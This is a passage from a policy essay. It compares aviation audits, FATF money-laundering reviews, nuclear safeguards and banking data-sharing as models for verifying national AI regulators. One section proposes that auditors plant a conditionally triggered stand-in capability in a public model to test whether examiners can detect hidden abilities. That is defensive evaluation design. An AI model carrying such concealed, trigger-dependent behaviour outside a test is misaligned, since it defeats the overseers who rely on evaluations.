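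Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, credits this duty with producing a culture of compliance, in which states follow the rules because their peers can see whether they do, and recommends something similar for AI. But ICAO's own figures suggest that many states struggle with the duty. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. About 80% have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that pilots use.

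To report a difference from an international standard, an authority has to understand the standard, know its own practice and compare the two. Many lack the staff for that, so concealment may not be the main reason differences go unreported. Even an honest authority will leave differences out if it is overstretched, and a reader who takes a blank entry to mean full compliance will often be wrong.

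Even so, the duty would be easy to adopt for AI and would reveal little secret information. Suppose the international standard requires a biological-weapons test before a developer uses a frontier model internally, and one country requires it only before public release. The country could report that difference in a sentence without mentioning any developer or model. Other governments would learn that "rule met" reflects a weaker requirement in that country than in their own. To deal with blank entries, the form could require an answer of "same" or "different" for each standard. An authority that had not checked would then at least have to make an explicit claim in its own name.

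### A money-laundering review, step by step

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades a country's laws and its results separately. The FATF's 40 Recommendations are measures that countries should have in place against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF and its regional partner bodies cover more than 200 countries and territories.

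A mutual evaluation begins with technical compliance. Assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with each Recommendation and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on it. The assessors are mostly officials from other countries, with backgrounds in law, financial supervision and policing, and a secretariat supports them.

They then judge effectiveness against 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors control the risks in banks and whether courts convict launderers and confiscate their money. They rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low. During a visit of about two weeks, assessors interview officials and private firms and examine statistics and case histories, from which the authorities can remove sensitive details. They do not audit individual banks. If a supervisor claims to be strict, the assessors can ask how many inspections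 it made, what it found and what penalties followed.

The draft goes to the country for comment and then to the plenary (the meeting of all members), which debates disputed ratings and adopts the report by consensus. The FATF publishes the full report, so the public learns much more than a percentage.

Poor results can put a country on the FATF's grey or black list. In the round of evaluations that began under the 2013 method, a country faced closer review if, for example, it was non-compliant or only partially compliant with 20 or more Recommendations. It normally had a year to improve. If serious problems remained, the FATF could put it on the grey list, which meant increased monitoring and an agreed action plan. The black list is for the most serious cases, and the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on it. Myanmar joined North Korea and Iran on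 the black list in October 2022.

### What listing does to money and laws

The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks and investors consult it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated its effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used machine learning to choose which of many other economic influences to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP.

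That is a surprisingly large number for a list without sanctions. Countries are often listed when they have other problems, and statistical controls may not remove all the effects of those problems. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found a decline of up to 10% in the number of payments that listed countries received from abroad, and no change in the number they sent. The two studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Together they make it likely that listing harms a country, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

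Listing also seems to change laws. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), studied when governments criminalized terrorist financing. She found that listing significantly increased the number that did so, even though the listing body has no power to punish anyone. She traced the pressure partly to international banks moving resources away from listed states.

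Passing a law, however, is the easiest way to get off a list. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but countries were much less effective in practice. For example, about half of the countries assessed had the necessary laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were effective at it. This gap resembles the one in aviation and appears even though the FATF grades effectiveness separately, though the separate grade at least makes it visible.

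#### Bargaining and harm to poorer countries

Because the plenary consists of governments, a rating can depend on diplomacy. In February 2018 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly resisted and then accepted an American-led proposal to grey-list Pakistan. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told party colleagues in 2021 that Pakistan was on the list because of his government's efforts. Pakistan did have deficiencies, and it came off the list in 2022 after completing its action plans. But when a rival takes credit for a country's rating, that country has little reason to think the rating is fair. The two leading powers in AI distrust each other, so every plenary on AI could turn into this kind of contest.

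Poorer countries suffer for a different reason. They have fewer trained supervisors and depend more on foreign banks, which may find it easier to drop a small market than to investigate each customer there. Ordinary businesses and families waiting for money from relatives abroad then bear the consequences of their government's failings. This may do little to reduce global money laundering if the country's financial sector is too small to play much part in it.

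The FATF accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its listing criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It will normally leave the least developed countries out of the listing process unless they pose a significant risk, and can give them up to two years to improve. In its new round of evaluations, it also gives more weight to effectiveness and reassesses each country sooner. Diplomacy can still influence the plenary's decisions. An AI body could limit this by having independent assessors set the ratings and letting governments decide only the consequences.

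### The Boeing 737 MAX and borrowed trust

Grading regulators is worthwhile mainly because it lets one authority rely on another's work. That reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other authorities, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), largely accepted its findings under agreements meant to avoid duplicate work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

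The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated the software as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents, and that the FAA was not sufficiently aware of the function. So an incomplete account passed from Boeing to the FAA and then to regulators abroad, even though the certificate was authentic.

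A better audit score would probably not have revealed the problem. ICAO checks whether an authority supervises the people to whom it delegates oversight, and nearly half of its members lack an effective documented process for this in airworthiness. But the FAA had long-established procedures for delegation. Its failure concerned one piece of software in one aircraft, which an audit of general methods could easily miss.

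Afterwards, foreign authorities relied on the FAA less. Most of them, starting with China's, grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. EASA carried out its own review and test flights, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The US Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. Authorities kept mutual recognition because none of them has the resources to certify every foreign aircraft from scratch. The sensible compromise is to accept routine findings and repeat the checks on whatever is new or could kill many people.

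AI authorities will face the same temptation to delegate, since the developer knows the model best and has the most skilled testers. If a developer tests its own model, the home authority accepts the result, and ten other countries rely on that authority, the model has been tested only once, by its developer. A second authority could repeat the biological-weapons test and accept the other results. If the home government refuses foreign access to the model, it should at least report whether its own staff ran the test or only read the developer's account.

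### Trial questions for an AI authority

An audit of AI regulators could begin with far fewer than 790 questions. The six below adapt aviation auditors' practice of asking for proof and the FATF's insistence on results. The question on delegation draws mainly on the 737 MAX case.

| Audit question | Evidence that would answer it | What the auditors need not see |
|---|---|---|
| Can the authority demand access to a model and stop its release, and has it ever used those powers? | The law, internal procedures, and the number and dates of orders | Company names and the contents of the orders |
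| Does it look for developers that have not registered? | Its search method, the types of records it compares, and how many cases it found for itself | Customer records and chip locations |
| Does it have enough qualified staff who are independent of the developers? | Posts, vacancies, qualifications, turnover and conflict-of-interest rules | The files the staff are working on |
| Can its examiners find a dangerous capability without the developer's help? | A practical examination on a model that the auditors supply | Any commercial model |
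| Does it get problems fixed? | A log with coded case numbers, severity, deadlines, actions and closing dates | The technical nature of each fault |
| Does it know which findings rest on someone else's work? | The share of tests that its own staff ran or repeated, and its rules for accepting foreign findings | Test questions, answers and scores |

The practical examination is the most useful of these because it measures skill directly. The auditors could take a model whose weights are already public, train it to show a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability only under certain conditions, and give the authority a week to find that ability. Good paperwork would not make up for missing it. The auditors would need a new model each time, since authorities would prepare for the old one.

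The log of problems is easier to fake. An authority could record trivial faults and close them promptly, or mark a serious case as closed when the developer had done nothing. To check for this, the auditors could choose a few case numbers at random and ask to see the files on the authority's premises, with technical passages covered. In a very sensitive case, both sides could agree on an examiner from a third country, who would read the covered passages and report only whether the closure was justified.

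The six marks should stay separate. If the international body averaged them, a high mark for an excellent law could offset a low mark for examiners who cannot find anything, as roughly happens when 790 questions count equally. The marks should also expire quickly, because an authority that was competent to test last year's models may not be able to test this year's. ICAO does about 15 audits a year across 193 countries. An AI body with the same capacity could visit every country that has a frontier developer each year, as well as some others.

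## Declaring and checking inventories: nuclear safeguards

Aviation auditors and money-laundering assessors judge an authority mainly by its laws, staff and case files. In nuclear safeguards, each country reports how much nuclear material it has, and the IAEA also sends inspectors to measure the material and check the figures. Safeguards are the closest precedent for a national report that an international body checks independently.

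*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for the safeguards agreements that countries without nuclear weapons sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA must detect in good time whether a significant quantity of this material has been diverted to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so it does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Its 35-country Board of Governors can act if it finds that inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted.

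### What a plant declares

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into weapons. These plants are among the hardest to check because inspectors cannot count liquids or powders item by item, as they can fuel rods.

The plant's operator reports to a national accounting office, which every country must maintain, and that office reports to the IAEA. The office must have a system for measuring what enters and leaves the plant, estimating the error in those measurements and taking inventory. The detailed records stay in the country for at least five years, and inspectors can read them there.

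Before nuclear material arrives at a plant, the country sends the IAEA the plant's design information, which covers its purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the route the material takes through it. An IAEA questionnaire for reprocessing plants (2002) also covers the chemical form of the feed and product, the plutonium content and the batch sizes, on pages marked confidential. If a country considers part of a design especially sensitive, it can keep those documents within its borders and let IAEA staff examine them there.

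The IAEA uses a plant's design to divide it into material balance areas, zones where everything that enters and leaves can be measured. A country can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that step without needing to watch the step itself.

The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* sets out three kinds of report that the country sends once the plant is running. An inventory change report lists every receipt, shipment and loss, batch by batch, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month. A physical inventory listing records each batch the operator found when taking stock. A material balance report compares the books with that count and is due within 30 days of it. Most entries are short codes. The fields in a form from the IAEA (2017) include the receiver of the material, the type of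 change and the point in the plant where the material was measured, with room for an explanatory note.

When more than a kilogram of plutonium is due to cross a border, the exporting and importing countries both notify the IAEA, so neither can easily falsify its figures without contradicting the other's.

States report quantities of nuclear material to the IAEA, which judges whether they comply. With compliance metadata, the national authority would make that judgment and report only its conclusion, without the quantities. An international AI body that copied the nuclear forms would be asking for more data than most governments are likely to share, but one that received only conclusions could not check the calculations behind them.

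### What the inspectors check

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, then the records with the material. They can watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates, check that the plant's instruments are properly calibrated and use their own. Under the IAEA template, the agency must make full use of the national accounting system and avoid repeating its work, but it must also make independent measurements.

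Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. If both are in order, the inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and without it inspectors would have to measure everything again. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

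The inspected country keeps some control over inspections. It can reject a proposed inspector and have its own officials accompany those it accepts. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed points in the plant. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium, although they can make some visits unannounced.

Routine inspection also has a yearly limit, measured in person-days. For a plutonium plant, the limit is 30 × √E, where E is the amount of plutonium in kilograms that the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. A plant that handles 8,000 kg can receive up to about 2,700 person-days of inspection, the work of nine full-time inspectors. The limit for a reactor is 50 person-days. Within these limits, the IAEA considers how good the national accounting system is, including whether it is independent of the plant's operator, so a competent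 national authority can reduce the amount of inspection its country receives.

### How much plutonium could go missing

At the end of the year, the accounts come down to one equation:

Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg when it takes stock. The material unaccounted for is 10 kg. The IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from roughly 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity". But the 10 kg difference could arise without anyone having taken plutonium, because measurements are inexact and some plutonium sticks to pipes and equipment.

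If measurements have a 1% error, the standard deviation on 8,000 kg of plutonium is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Even with no plutonium missing, about a third of such balances would differ from zero by more than 80 kg.

The IAEA therefore has to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest years, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much someone takes:

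| Plutonium taken in the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Removing one significant quantity, roughly enough material for one bomb, barely raises the chance of detection. The missing amount has to reach 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities, for a 95% chance of detection.

The plant in this example is a realistic size, since Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The assumption about error is harsh, because it has the instruments wrong in the same direction all year. If each month's error were independent, the standard deviation for a month would be about 6.7 kg, and a monthly balance would have a 95% chance of revealing a loss of 22 kg. That is much better, though still almost three significant quantities. Frequent balances help less against a persistent calibration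 fault, which can hide a small theft every month.

Large amounts of nuclear material can go unaccounted for without any theft. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, and most of it turned out to be residue inside the equipment. The template describes accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complementary. At a large plutonium plant, seals and cameras probably play more than a complementary role in deterring a small diversion, because a thief has to get the material past them whatever the accounts show.

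### Regional inspectors in Europe and South America

Some countries have a regional layer between the plant and the IAEA. The oldest, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), dates from 1957. Operators in EU countries send their accounts directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and passes the figures on to the IAEA. *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2006) gives guidance on inventory change and material balance reports like the IAEA's. Euratom also inspects civilian plants in France, which has nuclear weapons.

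For years, IAEA and Euratom inspectors often did the same work at the same plants. In 1992 the two agencies agreed to share instruments and laboratory analyses and to divide the inspection work. The IAEA relies on Euratom for a good deal of labour, but it keeps the right to make its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions.

Brazil and Argentina had each developed ways to enrich uranium outside international safeguards, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA lets the agencies coordinate their inspections and share equipment. The IAEA still verifies ABACC's findings, because the two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations.

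ABACC is an interesting model for the United States and China because inspectors from a rival country have a strong motive to be thorough. But Brazil and Argentina had already begun to reconcile politically. Neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect, and they had few technical secrets that would have changed the balance of power between them.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The IAEA template requires the agency to ask for only the minimum information it needs. The agency may not pass on what it learns to other countries, companies or the public, and only staff who need the information for their work may see it. The Board can receive specific details when it needs them for its duties. The agency can publish summaries of a country's material only if the Board decides to and the country agrees.

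A country may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The IAEA receives no classified information about the project, but the country must keep it informed of the total amount and composition of the material outside safeguards. A similar rule for AI would narrow the loophole for projects that move to a defence ministry, because the country would have to declare how much computing power moved with them.

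#### Managed access

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to these agreements that lets inspectors look for activities a country has not declared. The country may ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, the plant's security or knowledge that would help others build weapons. For example, it might cover equipment, switch off screens or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. The restrictions must still allow inspectors to establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

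Brazil and the IAEA reached this kind of bargain under the ordinary safeguards rules. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that panels would hide the machines and that inspectors could examine the pipes and connections around them. This gave inspectors what they needed to track the uranium without showing them how the centrifuges worked.

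#### A yes or no about a warhead

Arms-control researchers have worked on a harder version of this problem. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince inspectors that the container holds a real warhead, but measuring the warhead's radiation would reveal its design.

One answer is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement but shows only a green or red light. The device might check whether an object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether it exceeds an agreed amount. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

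The host fears that the box secretly records the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host can make the light turn green on command. They can build several identical copies of the box and let the inspector choose some at random to take apart. But the host will not hand over the copy that measured a real warhead, because it might still hold the data.

In *Nature* in 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the equipment never records the secret. The method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to a set of detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with counts. If 600 neutrons should get through the genuine warhead at one point, the host preloads that detector with 400 to bring the total to 1,000, and preloads the others to reach the same total. A genuine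 warhead therefore produces a count of about 1,000 at every detector, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

A cheating host could preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set prepared for the fake has a one-in-two chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it will give the wrong totals. The host has a 3% chance of cheating through five rounds without being caught.

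In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the principle on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads, and detected when an arrangement differed from the reference. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later used harmless stand-ins to demonstrate another method, which can also distinguish between isotopes. No treaty uses either method yet. Both also need a genuine reference warhead. If the host supplies a fake one, every later fake of the same design will pass, much as a cryptographic proof can rest on false records.

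### What went wrong in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported no diversion. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Under the rules in force before then, inspectors had in practice checked only declared material, at agreed points. The accounting had worked roughly as intended, but it could not reveal an undeclared programme.

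This discovery led to the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it also report on related research, uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past work with nuclear material even after a room has been cleared.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA found evidence against this when it analysed samples from the country's reprocessing plant. After separation, plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the proportion of americium shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same work.

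The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea stored more waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council. An agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme for some years, but North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had detected a discrepancy of a size that plant accounting alone would never have revealed, but the detection made little difference in the end.

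An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They also point out that the IAEA can only report what it finds and must leave sanctions to the Security Council.

#### Iran since June 2025

Until the middle of 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. On 12 June that year, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026.

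The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile just before the first attacks at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, enough for roughly ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the rest. By June 2026 the IAEA could not tell how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was, and did not know the exact location of one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Satellite images had shown vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but inspectors would have to visit to establish whether it was still there.

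The position was much the same in mid-November 2026. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of Iran's other nuclear sites, and that month the Board had referred Iran to the Security Council. In its latest report, the IAEA says it cannot rule out that declared material was diverted, but it does not accuse Iran of diverting any. An AI body would also need the option of an inconclusive finding when it can neither confirm nor disprove a country's reports. Otherwise it would have to either clear the country or accuse it without evidence.

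Besides objecting to the damage to its sites, Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. The US government has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. But the basic facts a country must declare, such as where its plants are and what they do, are also useful to anyone planning an attack. Confidentiality rules for the IAEA's staff cannot change that, and other governments may become more reluctant to declare their sites after seeing what happened to Iran's.

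### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them warn against simply copying the IAEA. Hatz argues the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it also shows what will not work.

AI chips are the closest counterpart to nuclear material, since both are physical and a country can count them. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz discusses, argues that checking AI agreements might become no harder than checking nuclear ones if governments concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance. But chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and swabbing a building's walls will not show that it once held a data centre.

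The balance equation can help account for chips, but it does not work for the models trained on them. If a thief copies a model's weights, the closing inventory does not change, and the material unaccounted for is still zero.

Misuse of a chip is also less visible than misuse of plutonium. To make a bomb, someone has to move the plutonium past the seals and cameras, but a developer can use the same chips for a forbidden training run without moving them. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which is much more sensitive than knowing where they are.

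The thresholds differ too, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little from year to year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the compute limit for AI whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. Governments would argue over each change.

Nuclear rules have changed slowly. The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq. At its recent pace, training compute would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to update its technical rules without renegotiating the whole text. The nuclear template allows this to a limited extent, since each country and the IAEA put the detailed procedures in a separate document that the two can change on their own.

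Critics also point out that private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear work. This objection seems weaker, because safeguards make a government answerable for all nuclear material under its jurisdiction, whoever runs the plant, and two-layer oversight of AI would work the same way.

The political differences are more serious. According to many of the works that Hatz reviews, governments have not reached the kind of agreement about the dangers of AI that they reached about the bomb after Hiroshima. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from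 getting the bomb. The treaty also let the superpowers keep their own weapons, and a similar exemption would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

Iran's fear of attack has a counterpart in AI. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable each other's AI infrastructure. If governments adopted that idea, a list of data centres made for inspectors would also show an attacker which sites to target. The international body might therefore do better to hold only each country's total and to check individual sites with the national authority present.

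AI oversight could easily adopt the nuclear practice of reporting how accurate each finding is. The IAEA's conclusion about each material balance area states how much material is unaccounted for and the accuracy of that figure. A compliance report of "rule met" gives no margin of error, although tests of AI models can also be wrong. Suppose auditors checked a national authority's biological-weapons test by giving its examiners 20 practice models with a hidden dangerous ability, and the examiners found the ability in 16. If the authority reported that result alongside its findings, other countries would know that the test might miss about one dangerous model in five, and could decide whether to ask for a second test.

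## Pooling confidential records: banking, tax and flight data

Nuclear inspectors can check one country's declaration at a time. But finding out how much the largest banks owe one another, or whether Italian and British investigators are looking for the same person, requires records from several countries at once. An international AI body would face similar questions if, for example, a customer split a forbidden training run among data centres in four countries and looked harmless to each national authority.

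Authorities in finance, tax and aviation have found several ways to combine records without opening their files to everyone:

| System | What stays local | What moves | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International banking statistics | Each bank's returns | National totals | The public, except for totals marked confidential |
| Data hub on the largest banks | Supervisors' other files | Figures on each bank, in a common template | Designated staff at the banks' home supervisors; a few international institutions see aggregates |
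| Derivatives trade repositories | Dealers' internal records | Details of every trade | Authorities with a legal right to the data |
| Matching of financial suspects | Names and case files | A coded filter | Agencies that the sender chooses |
| Automatic exchange of tax data | Records of individual transactions | Account holders' names, balances and income | The tax authority where the holder lives |
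| US flight-data archives, as first built | Recordings from each aircraft | Answers to common queries | Approved analysts; airlines see combined results |

### National totals and a hub for the largest banks

Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. For the BIS's international banking statistics, commercial banks report their foreign business to their own central bank, which adds up the figures and sends the totals to Basel. One set of tables breaks down banks' assets and liabilities by location and currency. Another shows how exposed each country's banks are to risks abroad.

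A national total can still reveal a single bank's business, for example when one bank does nearly all of a country's lending to Peru. Central banks can mark such entries as confidential, and the BIS then does not publish them.

Totals can reveal a lot about a whole system. In *The US Dollar Shortage in Global Banking* (2009), the BIS economists Patrick McGuire and Goetz von Peter combined several of these tables to estimate how far European banks had relied on short-term dollar borrowing before the financial crisis. They found that the banks had to keep refinancing a gap of at least $1 trillion. But national totals could not show which banks were in trouble, and one bank's surplus could hide another's shortage.

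Supervisors were reluctant to share figures for individual banks. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* describes an earlier exchange that deliberately left them out. After the financial crisis, the G20 countries backed a more detailed system, and in 2013 the BIS set up the International Data Hub, which stores confidential data on large banks' lending, funding and balance sheets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, designed a common template for the data. According to the FSB (2014), the template helps authorities see the links among the largest banks and their concentration in particular markets.

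Home supervisors supply the data, and the hub sends confidential reports back to designated members of their staff. If all the home supervisors agree, selected international institutions can receive special reports with aggregated figures. Nobody outside these bodies gets access. A committee of senior supervisors oversees the arrangement.

By 2023 the hub covered 25 of the banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system and five that matter mainly in their home countries, according to a speech from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023). The 30 banks came from 11 jurisdictions. The hub had studied problems such as banks holding assets in one currency and debts in another. FedFin's *Hsu Notes Benefits of International Data Hub, Warns of Nonbank Risks* reports that the acting head of the OCC valued the hub because it offered a view across banks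 that was hard to get elsewhere.

That view is incomplete, because the 25 banks were more than 80% of the global group but not all of it. The regular reports go to the countries where the banks have their headquarters, although a foreign bank's failure might do the most damage in a small country that only hosts its branches. An AI hub designed the same way would report to the few states with frontier developers, but not to most of the countries that use their models.

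The timing of reports can distort them too. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets out how supervisors combine banks' figures into scores, and banks that score above a cut-off must hold more capital. For most indicators, a bank's score is its share of the sample total, traditionally measured at the end of the year. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found signs that banks reduced some of their business just before that date. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. If an AI authority counted active chips on one announced day, operators could similarly switch some off just beforehand.

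### Derivatives records that authorities could not combine

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators did not know who stood to lose money on its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). Banks had agreed most of these contracts privately. In 2009, the G20 leaders decided that the parties must report all such trades to trade repositories, electronic registers that authorities can consult.

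The records soon became useful within single jurisdictions. In 2017 Bank of England researchers published a study that used repository data to reconstruct how the market in Swiss franc derivatives reacted when Switzerland suddenly stopped limiting the franc's value against the euro. The global market was much harder to view as a whole because the data was held in many repositories under different laws.

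In some countries, secrecy or data-protection law prevented a bank from naming the other party to a trade, so it reported the trade with the name hidden. US law at first let foreign authorities see a repository's data only if they promised to cover its legal costs from any lawsuit over the disclosure. Many authorities had no power to promise this, and Congress removed the condition in 2015. That year an FSB review found that legal barriers were still common, and members agreed to remove them by 2018.

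Even when authorities could share the records, they could not simply add them up. Suppose a bank in London and a bank in New York agree a $100 million contract, and each reports it to its own repository. Unless both reports carry the same trade identifier, an analyst who combines them will count $200 million. Regulators agreed on common identifiers for trades and products in 2017, and on common definitions for other important data in 2018. The EU, Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore did not introduce reporting rules based on these standards until 2024, 15 years after the original promise.

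### Matching suspects without exchanging lists

Every EU country has a financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. If the Italian unit asked all the others about a suspect, it would name that person to many authorities with no use for the information. FIU.net, the network that connects the units, offers a matching tool called ma3tch, short for "autonomous anonymous analysis".

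*Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) explains how the tool works. Geelhoed and Hoving studied FCInet, a network of tax and financial-crime investigators that uses the same method and funded their research.

The sending agency selects records, such as those of everyone it suspects of VAT fraud. The software puts names and dates of birth into a standard format, then turns each record into a set of numbers using rules that all members share. In Geelhoed and Hoving's simplified example, each suspect's record becomes seven numbers between 1 and 30. The software merges all the suspects' numbers into a row of 30 ones and zeros, in which a one in the twelfth place means that at least one suspect's numbers include 12. This row is the filter, and the sender decides which agencies receive it.

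The receiving agency applies the same rules to its own suspects. In the example, all of Luca Brasi's numbers fall on ones in the filter, so he is a match. One of Moe Greene's numbers is 18, where the filter has a zero, so he cannot be on the sender's list with those details. Only the receiver learns of a match. To get the file, it must request it through the usual legal channels.

#### False matches

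A stranger can match by accident if all his numbers point to positions that other people's numbers have set to 1. The filter in the example holds three suspects and has 17 ones in its 30 positions, so if a stranger's seven numbers were random, the chance of a false match would be (17/30)⁷, or about 2%.

Real filters are much longer. Ma3tch can use Bloom filters, a standard version of this idea, and *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) gives the formula for their size:

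Number of bits = −(number of records × ln(false-match rate)) ÷ (ln 2)²

A Bloom filter for 10,000 suspects needs about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, for a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 40,500 bits for a rate of 1 in 7. It never misses a record that went into it, but two agencies can still miss a shared suspect if they registered him under different aliases.

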